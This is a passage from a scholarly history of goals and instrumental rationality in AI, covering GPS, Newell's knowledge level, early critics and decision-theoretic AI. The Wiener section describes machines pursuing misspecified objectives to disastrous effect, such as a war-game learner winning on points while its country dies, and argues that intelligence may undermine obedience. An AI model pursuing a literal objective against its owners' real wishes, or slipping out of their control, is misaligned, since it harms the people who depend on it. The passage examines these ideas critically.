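GPS can abandon a subgoal because it duplicates an earlier one, because it looks too hard or because no untried method remains. The difficulty test applies only to reduce goals, because only they contain a difference to rank. None of the three tests concerns the value of the top goal. Work on the top goal stops when the program attains it, runs out of things to try or exceeds its limits on effort or depth. GPS-2-2 has a routine for generalising the top goal, but it leaves the target unchanged and widens only the starting point,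 using formulas that the program has already derived from the original one.

This design suited its purpose, because a theorem prover should prove the theorem it is given. But Newell and Simon gave GPS no way to question its final goals, so its behaviour cannot show whether a more capable problem solver would need one. A real father who found his car battery dead might decide to keep his son at home that day, but GPS has no step at which it could abandon its top goal.

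GPS-2-2 had one other finished task, the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals. Three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and cannibals who outnumber the missionaries on either bank will eat them. The rule about outnumbering is part of the information given to GPS for this task, separate from the core of the program. If a programmer swapped the two names in the rule, the same search would protect the cannibals from the missionaries.

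### Two hypotheses about intelligence

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon drew general claims from two decades of programming. They said that all information processing by computers serves some end, and that we measure a system's intelligence by "its ability to achieve stated ends" despite the difficulties its environment presents.

This test reflects the instrumental view because it judges a program by whether it achieves its ends, without assessing the ends themselves. A program that abandoned a task because it had turned out to be pointless would fail. Elsewhere in the lecture, Newell and Simon describe intelligent behaviour as appropriate to "the ends of the system", which makes the ends sound like the machine's own. Whether they are the machine's own matters little for GPS, whose only ends were those that somebody had stated, but it would matter more for a machine that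 acquired ends in some other way.

The first of Newell and Simon's claims, the physical symbol system hypothesis, is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into structures called expressions. It has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out. An ordinary computer with a suitable program meets these conditions.

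Newell and Simon presented their claim that symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for intelligence as an empirical one, comparable to the germ theory of disease, and said that it could be false. Their evidence for sufficiency was working programs. Their evidence for necessity came mainly from psychology, where programs had reproduced some human problem solving. They also pointed out that no rival theory was specific enough to compete. That was a fair point in 1976, but the lack of a rival theory is a poor reason to conclude that symbol systems are necessary.

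Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol system requires it to have processes that can modify any expression in arbitrary ways. A goal in GPS is itself a structure of symbols, so the definition allows a system to rewrite its own top goal. Their programs had a fixed top goal, but their general theory of intelligent machines does not require one. The theory also contains no standard for judging whether a rewritten goal is better than the old one.

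The second claim, the heuristic search hypothesis, is that symbol systems solve problems by generating structures and modifying them until one passes a test for solutions. Stating a problem means providing that test and a generator of possible solutions. The system usually stops at the first structure that passes, which is satisficing in Simon's sense.

Take the equation 5x + 3 = 2x + 12. A stupid generator would try one number after another. A better one compares the equation with the form that the answer must have, which is x alone on one side and a number on the other:

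1. There is an unwanted 2x on the right, so it subtracts 2x from both sides and gets 3x + 3 = 12.
2. There is an unwanted 3 on the left, so it subtracts 3 and gets 3x = 9.
3. There is an unwanted factor of 3, so it divides by 3 and gets x = 3.

In some problems, each step removes a difference between the current state and the goal, as in GPS, and the generator never has to backtrack. In most, the lines to examine multiply with every step, as they did in Simon's chess positions. Chess programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches, while the strongest grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence, and that intelligence in a system with limited resources consists in making "wise choices" about what to do next.

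Aristotle would have called the programs' skill cleverness, because their choices count as wise if they lead quickly to a structure that passes the test, whether or not the test itself was wisely chosen.

### How general the method was

Ohlsson (2012) writes in *The Problems with Problem Solving* that GPS was the closest thing to a working artificial intelligence anyone had seen when UNESCO held the first international conference on information processing in Paris in 1959. In 1976, Newell and Simon reported that heuristic search programs played chess, proved theorems in some areas and solved many puzzles about as well as competent amateurs. Very few performed at a professional level, the best known being Arthur Samuel's checkers program and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds. Programs that had to interpret scenes or speech, or control a robot in real time, were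 still far below human ability.

Newell and Simon also thought brute-force search was an unpromising way to play good chess. They turned out to be wrong. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined up to about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

Ohlsson, a psychologist who trained in Newell and Simon's methods at Carnegie-Mellon University, argues that GPS failed as a general theory of human problem solving. In many tasks people do not use means-ends analysis, and may instead reason by analogy or take whatever step seems to lead forwards. The psychologist James Greeno found in 1974 that people solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle in short runs of correct forward moves, without building the stack of subgoals that GPS did. Two people often solve the same problem differently, so a program that fits one may not fit the other.

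Ohlsson's other main objection is that GPS was less independent of its tasks than its name suggested, because somebody had to build a new table connecting differences with operators for each kind of problem. Newell's guide supports this. The core of GPS-2-2, which did not refer to any particular task, took up about 4,700 words of memory. The information for logic needed another 2,100 words, and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle needed 900. To add a new kind of task, a programmer had to supply, among other things, a ranking of its differences and a routine for comparing its objects. Later programs that imitated experts, such as those for medical diagnosis, relied mostly on detailed knowledge of their field and did well with little attention to general methods.

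The person who describes a problem to a program may already have solved much of it. Amarel analysed how different formulations of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle affect how efficiently a program can solve it. Another favourite example among researchers was a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, where the task is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the remaining 62. A program that tries out arrangements faces an enormous search. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. Once someone thinks of counting colours, it is obvious that the dominoes cannot cover the board. In 1980 Newell remarked that nobody had yet stated the task of finding such a representation in a form that a program could tackle.

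None of this refutes the broader idea of heuristic search, which Ohlsson still considers central to explaining how people solve unfamiliar problems, though seriously incomplete. He recalls that in the early 1970s Newell and Simon themselves urged researchers to find out where problem spaces come from. A problem space is a person's own representation of a problem, and on Ohlsson's account it includes the goal, so a full answer would have to explain where the goal comes from. By the early 1970s, the psychologist Ulric Neisser and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had complained that programs like GPS misrepresented human aims.

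In most later work on problem solving, the problem still came from outside the system. *Problem Solving*, an overview that runs from GPS to the planning systems of the 1980s, defines a problem solver as something that receives a problem and must find a solution. Newell continued to pursue generality. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) describe the ultimate goal of their work as the foundation for a system that could perform "the full range of cognitive tasks", using whichever methods suited each task.

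### The Knowledge Level

While researchers were losing faith in a single general method, Newell looked for a way to describe an intelligent agent without mentioning methods. He presented the result, *The Knowledge Level*, on 19 August 1980 in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He published it in 1981 and again, in a research journal, in 1982.

Engineers already described a computer at several levels, such as circuits carrying voltages or a program manipulating symbols. A person can work at one of these levels without knowing much about the other. Newell proposed a further level above the program, where the system is an agent with goals, knowledge and a body that can act. A single law, the principle of rationality, governs what the agent does. If it knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

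People often use this kind of description. In one of Newell's examples, someone waiting at a restaurant says that his friend knows where it is and promised to meet him there, so he cannot understand why she hasn't arrived. He predicted her behaviour from what she knows and wants, without any theory of her brain. If she never comes, he cannot tell from her absence alone whether she forgot where the restaurant was or no longer wanted to meet him. Newell calls goals relatively stable characteristics that an observer can infer from behaviour. Without some stability, the observer could explain any action by supposing that the goal had just changed.

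Newell defines a goal as a body of knowledge about a state of affairs that the agent strives to bring about. A goal therefore has the same kind of content as a belief and, unlike Hume's passions, represents something. A woman may know what her kitchen would look like painted yellow whether or not she wants it yellow. Newell's goals are "structurally distinguished from the main body of knowledge" only because they play a different part in producing behaviour.

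In Newell's account, new knowledge can lead an agent to select different actions, and acting can add to its knowledge, but he gives no principle by which knowledge would change a goal. He also puts no limit on which states of affairs can be goals. However, his paper does not discuss whether every combination of knowledge and goals is possible.

Newell says that his theory of the knowledge level refines an existing view of adaptive systems, which holds that a well-adapted agent's behaviour depends on its task and environment and reveals little about its internal structure. He traces Simon's interest in this view back to *Administrative Behavior*, and notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett independently described almost the same class of systems. For Dennett, treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires is a stance that an observer adopts. Newell insists that the knowledge level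 really exists in the machine, but says that his hypothesis might be "dead wrong".

Newell's principle differs from the concept of rationality most economists use because it does not contain "any notion of optimal or best". If two actions lead to the goal, the principle selects both and provides no way to choose between them. An agent prefers the easier one only if it also has the goal of saving effort. For an agent with several goals, Newell adds the rule that it prefers an action that achieves all of them.

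That rule fails if no single action serves every goal. In that case, Newell allows the agent to prefer some goals to others. These preferences do not rest on knowledge of how well each goal would serve a higher one, since there may be no higher one. A follower of Hume would say that such preferences cannot rest on knowledge of any kind. Newell excludes only knowledge of how goals serve higher ones, so his wording is compatible with the view that an agent could know one goal to be more worthwhile than another.

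Newell knew that decision theory could settle all such conflicts between goals by giving the agent preferences over every possible situation. But he thought this "abandons the enterprise" of explaining actions by what the agent knows about its surroundings and what it wants to achieve. If the theorist writes down in advance which option the agent prefers in each situation, the agent's knowledge no longer helps explain its actions. Later textbooks nevertheless gave their agents utility functions.

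Newell believed that no principle could determine what an agent does in every case, and he illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king puts his daughter's lover in an arena with two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful woman whom he must marry. The princess has found out which is which and knows that the woman is her chief rival. She signals to her lover to open one of the doors, and he does, but the story ends before the reader learns what is behind it.

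An observer who knew everything the princess knew and both things she wanted still could not predict her signal. Newell says the dilemma is hers and not a flaw in the theory. She does decide, but perhaps by a process that can be described only at the lower level of symbols and the operations on them. If she spent the night weighing her lover's death against his life with her rival, and came to see one as worse than she had thought, an opponent of the instrumental view would call that reasoning about ends. Newell's account does not rule out such reasoning, but his principle of rationality does not cover it.

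## Early objections to the instrumental view, 1947 to 1976

By 1980, when Newell left reasoning about ends out of his principle of rationality, critics had been objecting to that omission for more than thirty years. The German philosopher Max Horkheimer published his objection in 1947, the same year as Simon's *Administrative Behavior*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*, he had moved his research institute to Columbia University in 1934 and become an American citizen in 1940.

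### Horkheimer on reason and power

Horkheimer (1947), in *Eclipse of Reason*, uses "subjective reason" for what amounts to instrumental rationality. He contrasts it with the "objective reason" of Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists. These philosophers thought the world itself had a rational order, and that a person's life was reasonable to the extent that it fitted that order. They also valued skill in finding means to ends, but only as a limited part of reason.

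Horkheimer argues that critical thinking first dissolved superstition and then dismissed the idea of a rational order as another delusion. *End of Reason* notes that John Locke still listed the "final cause" among the meanings of "reason". People still consider the other functions on Locke's list rational, but no longer the final cause.

Horkheimer's main worry is political. He argues that if reason deals only with means, and powerful economic groups find it useful to abolish majority rule and set up a dictatorship, "no objection founded on reason can be opposed to their action". Someone could warn them that the plan might hurt their own interests, but on this view they would be foolish not to try it if it had a real chance of success. The statement that justice is better than injustice would have no more standing than the statement that red is more beautiful than blue.

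He makes the same complaint about Max Weber. In his reading, Weber did not believe that reason could tell a better end from a worse one, even in value-rational action.

The best reply comes from Bertrand Russell, whom Horkheimer quotes. Russell held that a judgement of fact is true or false whatever anyone thinks of it, but he could find no similar property in ethical judgements. He condemned horrible things anyway, and Horkheimer credits him with "the courage of inconsistency". But a person can consistently hate dictatorship, fight it and deny that reason condemns it. They can also do a good deal against a dictator with instrumental reason alone, by exposing his false claims, as Simon proposed doing with *Mein Kampf*, or by organising his opponents.

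A well-informed dictator's aims can be mistaken only if there are truths about which ends are worth having. The unpleasant consequences of denying such truths are not evidence that they exist. Horkheimer also concedes that reason "has never really directed social reality", so it is doubtful that reviving belief in objective reason would restrain anyone.

### Wiener on the purpose put into the machine

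Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He accepted that a machine pursues an aim somebody has given it, and thought the danger came from this.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, first attacks the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. The simplest game-playing programs gave fixed weights to factors such as pieces won and mobility, then chose the move with the highest total. A learning program periodically worked out which weights would best have separated its wins from its losses, then played on with those. At checkers, such a program could clearly outplay its programmer after 10 to 20 hours. The programmer had not foreseen the new weights, but he had chosen the aim of winning, and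 the program never changed it.

Wiener then imagines a learning machine that decides when to launch missiles. Enough real wars to teach it would probably have wiped out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. In another example, a factory programmed for maximum productivity makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner is bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compares such machines with the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

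In each case the means achieve the specified goal. The factory makes as many bottles as it can, so it has performed well by a purely instrumental standard. The owner made the mistake of specifying bottles when he wanted profit.

A wrongly specified purpose is not enough for disaster, since an owner who watched his stock every week would lose little money. Wiener adds that a machine can act faster than people can understand what it is doing. He compares its operators to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls because he cannot feel the position of his body. He concludes that if we cannot intervene in time, we had better be sure that the machine's purpose is what we really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

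Arthur Samuel, who had written the best-known checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* a few months later. He insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He seems not to have changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised an earlier paper by Wiener as level-headed because, unlike some of Wiener's later papers, it did not portray computers as very harmful.

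Samuel was right about where the aims of programs in 1960 came from, but his account does little to remove the danger. Even without a will of its own, the bottle factory can ruin its owner by carrying out his stated intention and the subsidiary intentions that follow from it.

Another of Wiener's arguments fits the instrumental picture less well. He says that slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. A clever Greek slave, for example, must often have controlled his less intelligent Roman master. This suggests that intelligence itself makes an agent less likely to keep the goals it has been given. But the Greek had purposes of his own before he was enslaved, and his intelligence may only have helped him pursue them. The comparison therefore does not show that a machine without such purposes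 would acquire any by becoming more intelligent.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has quoted Wiener's warning in his later criticism of machines with fixed objectives, so Wiener's influence on him is documented. Other later arguments may only resemble Wiener's. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes its author's surprise at how much the paper overlaps with the forum's own discussions of AI risk, which suggests that people there had not generally been working from Wiener.

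### Neisser's objection and Simon's reply

In a 1963 article in *Science*, Ulric Neisser argued that computer programs lacked three features of human thought. Human thinking is part of a long process of growth. It begins in close association with emotions and never entirely loses that connection. Almost everything people do also serves several motives at once, whereas every subgoal in a program such as GPS derived from a single top goal.

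Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, agreed that these were gross differences between people and existing programs. He tried to answer the second and third objections and left growth for another paper.

Simon started with a mind that does only a few things at a time and works through a hierarchy of routines. To walk to the 1400 block of a street, for instance, a person repeats "walk the length of a block" and "cross an intersection" until he gets there. A routine can end in one of four ways:

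- It achieves its goal, such as finding a proof or a checkmate.
- It achieves the goal well enough, for example by finding a chess move that wins at least a pawn.
- It runs out of time, and may then settle for the best option so far.
- It has tried a certain set of methods and they have all failed.

One mind can serve many goals by taking them in turn, because routines end. If a man gets hungry while writing a letter, eating can wait in a queue until he finishes. The queue works only if all his needs together take up a small part of his time and hunger starts early enough for him to find food before he starves. He can instead set aside fixed periods for regular needs such as sleep.

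A single goal may also have several conditions attached. In Simon's example, a gentleman satisfies his hunger by dressing for dinner and eating legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork. Simon says we could equally call dining in a dinner jacket the goal, though he grants in a footnote that hunger may be more fundamental in some sense. In his view, programs look single-minded mainly because their programmers have given them oversimplified criteria, not because they lack the machinery for more complex ones.

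Handling goals in a queue is too slow when a car is coming, so Simon added an interruption mechanism that constantly monitors for urgent conditions and can set aside whatever the mind is doing. Loud noises, bodily needs and anxious memories can all trigger it. For bodily needs, he proposed a drive that grows with the hours of deprivation and interrupts once it reaches a threshold. For example, if thirst grows by two points an hour and hunger by one, and each interrupts at eight points, a clerk who eats and drinks at noon will break off for water at four o'clock and for food at eight.

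Simon identified much of what people call emotion with this mechanism. A sudden threat replaces the current goals with new ones and arouses the body, and the person feels the arousal as fear. The new goals can be elaborate, as when a trained soldier hears aircraft approaching. Practice reduces the need for interruption. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but a skilled cyclist has a single program for talking and balancing. Simon also used this idea to explain why dealing with other people is so emotional. They interrupt us often because they are the most active and unpredictable part of our surroundings. An experienced salesman finds customers less stressful because he can predict them.

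This answers the objection as Neisser worded it, because a system like Simon's would have many motives, and some of them could affect the same action. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) draws on Simon's paper for its account of human motivation, in which people have several independent motivators and no single top-level goal explains their behaviour.

But Simon's system still receives its goals from outside its reasoning. He defined motivation as whatever controls attention at a given time, so his theory explains which goal gets attention but not which goal deserves it. Suppose a doctor has to choose between telling a patient the truth and sparing his feelings. Simon's mechanisms might predict which consideration would win, based on its urgency or its place in the queue, but they include no step at which the doctor could conclude that the other one should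 have won.

The skilled cyclist comes closest to acquiring a new goal, but her goal combines two she already had. Answering Neisser's first objection, about growth, would have required Simon to say more about where goals come from, but he postponed it. A follower of Hume would not object to any of this.

### Dreyfus on ends that nobody has fixed beforehand

Hubert Dreyfus attacked an assumption that Simon's reply had not addressed, that an agent has definite descriptions of its goals before it looks for ways to reach them. GPS could not start until someone had entered the formula it was to produce. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that human needs are often indeterminate, and that people discover what they needed only when they find it.

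Dreyfus gave the example of falling in love. A man may be restless without knowing what he lacks. He did not need this particular woman before he met her, but he does once he loves her. He then comes to understand his earlier restlessness as a need for this relationship. Dreyfus denied that the man had matched her to a list of requirements.

Some of Dreyfus's other arguments had already drawn scorn. Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* mocks a 1967 paper for suggesting that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert correctly regarded the arm's speed as a routine technical problem, but Dreyfus's argument about needs does not depend on it. Dreyfus directed that argument at digital computers that follow explicit rules, and allowed that an artificial agent made of components sufficiently like a human being's might have needs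 like ours.

Simon's work suggests in reply that an agent can have a test for success without a description of what will pass it, like his organism tasting cheese for the first time. A designer could build in only a signal of satisfaction and let the agent learn everything more specific from experience, including what sets off the signal.

The idea that people want things only for the feeling they produce explains a taste for cheese better than it explains love. A man in love wants the woman herself, and he would refuse a pill that produced the same satisfaction without her. If so, experience has given him a new final goal that is not just a means to a feeling, and his ends were neither fixed nor explicit when he started.

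Dreyfus's example of a man who gains a new goal by falling in love counts heavily against treating human ends as a fixed list. It hardly counts against Hume's claim that reason does not supply those ends, because nobody falls in love by reasoning.

### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that some people took it seriously as a step towards automated therapy. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that computers should not do certain tasks even if they can.

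Simon was one of Weizenbaum's targets. A review in Science in Christian Perspective highlights Weizenbaum's use of a passage in which Simon suggests that an ant is quite simple as a behaving system and that its path looks complex mainly because the ground is complex. Simon then proposes to explore the same hypothesis with "man" in place of "ant".

Weizenbaum also attacked what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason. One of his examples, repeated in a University of St Andrews lecture on his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, concerns scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think it enough to oppose the bombing on moral grounds, so they accepted the military's aim and suggested another means to it, the widespread use of landmines.

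John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and led the field at Stanford, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly. He called it moralistic and associated it with the "new left". He also objected that Weizenbaum condemned some experiments and applications as "obscene" without showing that they were dangerous or would fail. Weizenbaum (1976) replied point by point in *A Response to John McCarthy*.

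McCarthy misread Weizenbaum's book as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum had written that he saw "no way to put a bound on" the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He argued that a computer learns from a different life from a person's, so its intelligence must remain alien to ours in some human affairs.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed more substantially about psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine treating patients if it cured them. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. He feared that a machine's patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects, which he would not call a cure in any reasonable sense.

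In his test, McCarthy takes the goal of therapy as given, but Weizenbaum disputes what that goal is. McCarthy could have added self-respect to the list of things a cure must preserve, as Simon adds a dinner jacket to hunger. Researchers could then check whether machine therapy damages self-respect, and Weizenbaum's fear might prove unfounded. But someone would still have to decide whether self-respect belongs on the list, which can't be settled by counting recovered patients.

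McCarthy's best point was about who would make such decisions. Weizenbaum had written that anyone with a firm sense of their own identity does not need to ask how to act. McCarthy found this menacing because he thought that applying it to particular cases would take a priesthood, and that priests gather quickly around any potential centre of power. Weizenbaum said he had meant the opposite, that nobody needs experts to tell them what is right. But his remark gives two people who both have that sense of identity no way to resolve a disagreement about machine therapy. An explicit criterion, even a crude one, at least lets outsiders see the basis for a decision.

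Two other Stanford scientists, who had both worked on the chemistry program DENDRAL, were kinder to the book. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought that even readers who already understood computers could benefit from the book's challenge to sharpen their moral criteria. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in a review with the same title, called the book a mosaic of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading".

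### Moral danger and misdescription

Horkheimer and Weizenbaum mainly objected that the instrumental view is morally dangerous, because people who hold it stop asking whether their aims are good. Neisser and Dreyfus objected that it misdescribes intelligence, or at least human intelligence. Evidence for one objection is not evidence for the other. Scientists who proposed landmines may have reasoned badly about ends even if Hume was right about motivation, and Dreyfus could be right about love even if nobody had ever misused a computer.

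The two complaints can conflict. Wiener's warning is most worrying if the instrumental view describes machines correctly. If greater intelligence led an automated bottle factory to consider what its bottles were for, and to care about that purpose, it might stop in time. A critic who thinks real intelligence includes judging ends well therefore has less reason to fear very intelligent machines, unless the critic also thinks machines could be powerful without that kind of intelligence. Weizenbaum could make both complaints because he expected a computer's intelligence to remain alien to ours, however much it grew.

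Horkheimer suggests another connection between examining ends and finding means. He writes that subjective reason loses its power to discover new kinds of content, like a razor blade sharpened too often. If that were literally true of machines, one that never examined its ends would eventually become bad at finding means too. Deep Blue is a counterexample in one narrow field, since it beat Kasparov without evaluating whether chess was worth playing. But the rules of chess define winning, whereas the owner of a bottle factory may have to work out what he wants from it as he runs it.

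## Decision theory enters AI, 1977 to 2019

GPS either produced the formula someone had asked for or failed, and it had no way to represent a success whose drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Most practical aims can be met to different degrees. The owner of a bottle factory wants more profit rather than less, dislikes risk, and might give up some profit for a quieter life. In the late 1970s, a few AI researchers began to represent such aims as decision theory does, with a utility function that assigns a score to every outcome.

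### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Why should a rational agent multiply utilities by probabilities and add up the results, as the physician and the poisoner did with their doses? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947). They imagined an agent choosing between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In modern textbooks, their assumptions about its preferences usually appear as four axioms:

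- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that yields A or C to one that yields B or C with the same probabilities.

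The theorem shows that any agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms has a utility function and prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

Suppose Ann would rather spend a week in Rome than at home, and a week at home than in hospital. Let Rome have a utility of 1 and hospital a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed week at home and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of Rome and a 0.3 chance of hospital, then home has a utility of 0.7. An even chance of Rome or home therefore has an expected utility of 0.85, and she should prefer it to a gamble with a 0.8 chance of Rome and a 0.2 chance of hospital, which has an expected utility of 0.8.

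The theorem says nothing about which preferences to have. Someone who longs for the hospital and dreads Rome can satisfy every axiom. (The computer scientist Steve Omohundro later used such axioms to predict how advanced AI systems would behave.)

People often break the independence axiom. The French economist Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953 that many would choose a certain one million over a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility function fits both choices. This counts against the theory as a description of people, but engineers could still use it as a standard for machines.

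They used the theorem in reverse, however. It starts with Ann's preferences, and the numbers summarise them. A new program has no preferences, so its designers write down the numbers and its preferences follow from those.

### The hungry monkey

Feldman and Sproull (1977), in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, applied decision theory to a classic exercise in which a hungry monkey is in a room where bananas hang out of reach. Given the goal "fed", an older kind of planner returns four steps: walk to a box, push it under the bananas, climb it and eat. If there are four boxes, the planner can produce a plan for each but cannot rank the plans.

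Feldman and Sproull assigned a utility of 200 to eating and 0 to giving up. They subtracted 1 for each unit of distance walked, 10 for each unit a box was pushed, 20 for climbing and 5 for eating. For the best box, B, the deductions were 13 for walking and 36 for pushing, so a successful meal had a net utility of 200 − 13 − 36 − 20 − 5 = 126.

Some boxes, though, were cardboard and would collapse under the monkey, which would then have spent 69 on walking, pushing and climbing for nothing. If box B had a 0.8 probability of being wooden, the plan's expected utility was 0.8 × 126 + 0.2 × (−69) = 87. With this number as a guide, a program could look for improvements:

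| Plan for box B | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Look first from a distance (costs 20, right nine times in ten) | 69 |
| Use the box without testing it | 87 |
| Thump the box on reaching it (costs 10, always right) | 88 |
| Use the box untested, with box C as a backup | 96 |
| The best combination of tests and backups | 105 |
| Free and perfect tests of every box | 121 |

The information gained by looking from a distance isn't worth the effort. Thumping a box is only just worth the effort, because it saves the monkey from pushing a useless one.

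A goal that is either met or unmet is equivalent to a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A monkey with that utility function would maximise its chance of being fed regardless of effort, and would cross the room to thump every box if doing so raised that chance at all. A finer scale of utility lets the monkey decide that some improvements aren't worth the effort.

Planning also uses resources, so Feldman and Sproull proposed a rule for when to stop. The program compares the expected utility of its present plan with an upper bound on what more planning could achieve. The plan with box C as a backup had an expected utility of 96 and an upper bound of 104, so more planning could add at most 8. They admitted that the rule was crude, since the expected benefit of planning would be a better guide than the maximum.

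Simon's house seller faced a similar problem in deciding when to stop looking for buyers. But Feldman and Sproull do not mention satisficing, and the only work by Simon they cite is a 1958 paper on chess programs, written with Newell and Shaw. This suggests that they came to the problem of limited deliberation through decision theory and robotics rather than through Simon.

Three years later, Newell complained that using decision theory means giving up on explaining actions by what an agent knows and wants. This complaint only partly applies to the monkey. The program works out which box the monkey prefers from the positions of the boxes, the costs of the steps and the value of a meal, so what the monkey knows still helps to explain what it does. But the meal is worth 200 only because two researchers chose that number. If they had chosen 60, the untested plan would have had an expected utility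 of −25, and the monkey should not have tried to get the meal.

### Expert systems and stated goals

Expert systems were programs that gave specialist advice, for example on which antibiotic to prescribe. Many used hand-written rules and improvised scores for the strength of evidence, partly because a proper calculation could require a huge number of conditional probabilities, which are hard to get from human experts. By 1988, researchers had found more manageable ways to represent probabilities and decisions, and had begun to analyse the weaknesses of the improvised scores. *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988) surveyed this work and argued that AI and the decision sciences had "common roots" and similar goals.

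The rule "if infection is likely, give the drug" combines a probability with an unstated value judgement about how likely is likely enough, and decision theory separates the two. Suppose the drug does 30 units of good for an infected patient and 10 units of harm to a healthy one. If the probability of infection is p, treatment is worthwhile when 30p is greater than 10(1 − p), which means when p is above 0.25. For a patient who dreads the side effects and puts the harm at 30, the threshold rises to 0.5. The patient's values therefore set the threshold that p, estimated from the evidence, must exceed. Simon had wanted to separate facts from values in this way in *Administrative Behavior*, and a program that uses decision theory can do so explicitly.

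The program still needs someone to supply the values, and people do not have ready-made utility functions. *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory* (Doyle and Thomason, 1999) gives the example of Aethelred, who tells a planning expert that he wants to retire at 60, partly because he is increasingly uneasy about his health. His stated goal is one part of a mixture of beliefs and preferences, and traditional decision theory has no formal way to express such a goal. A good adviser would explore the goal's implications but also be willing to challenge it.

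Hume could have explained Aethelred's case, because Aethelred wants to retire at 60 mostly as a means to other things. But the example shows that a goal someone types into a machine may be a poor guide to what they want.

### Metareasoning and bounded optimality

Decision theory also brought back the problem that had led Simon to bounded rationality, which is that few agents can calculate the best action in time. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, which is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds.

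Metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, treats each step of thought as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. Suppose a chess program estimates that move A gives it a 0.60 chance of winning and move B a 0.55 chance. If it searches further, there is a 0.2 chance it will revise B to 0.75 and a 0.8 chance it will revise B to 0.50. After the search, it can expect a 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.63 chance of winning, 0.03 more than if it plays A at once. It should search if using the time lowers its chance of winning by less than that. If the search could not raise B above 0.60, it would be worthless, because the program would play A anyway. Liu (1999), summarising a chapter of *Do the Right Thing* (1991) by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, gives the two cases in which computation is not worthwhile as when the loss from the time used exceeds the gain and when the result cannot change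 the decision.

But deciding what to think about takes time too, and Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that it is often harder than deciding what to do. They therefore look for the best program rather than the best action or line of thought. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine could run would do better, on average, in the environments it faces.

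A small example from their paper shows the difference. A machine has three decision rules. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 8 seconds away, the machine should run the third rule. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the third rule has a 0.3 probability of finishing in time and an expected quality of 0.21. Running the first rule and then the second gives a higher expected quality, 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, so the best program leaves out the third rule even though that rule gives the best answers.

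According to a summary by Furcy (1999), Russell and Wefald had already proposed in their book to redefine AI as the design of such agents. Russell made the case again in *Rationality and Intelligence* (1997).

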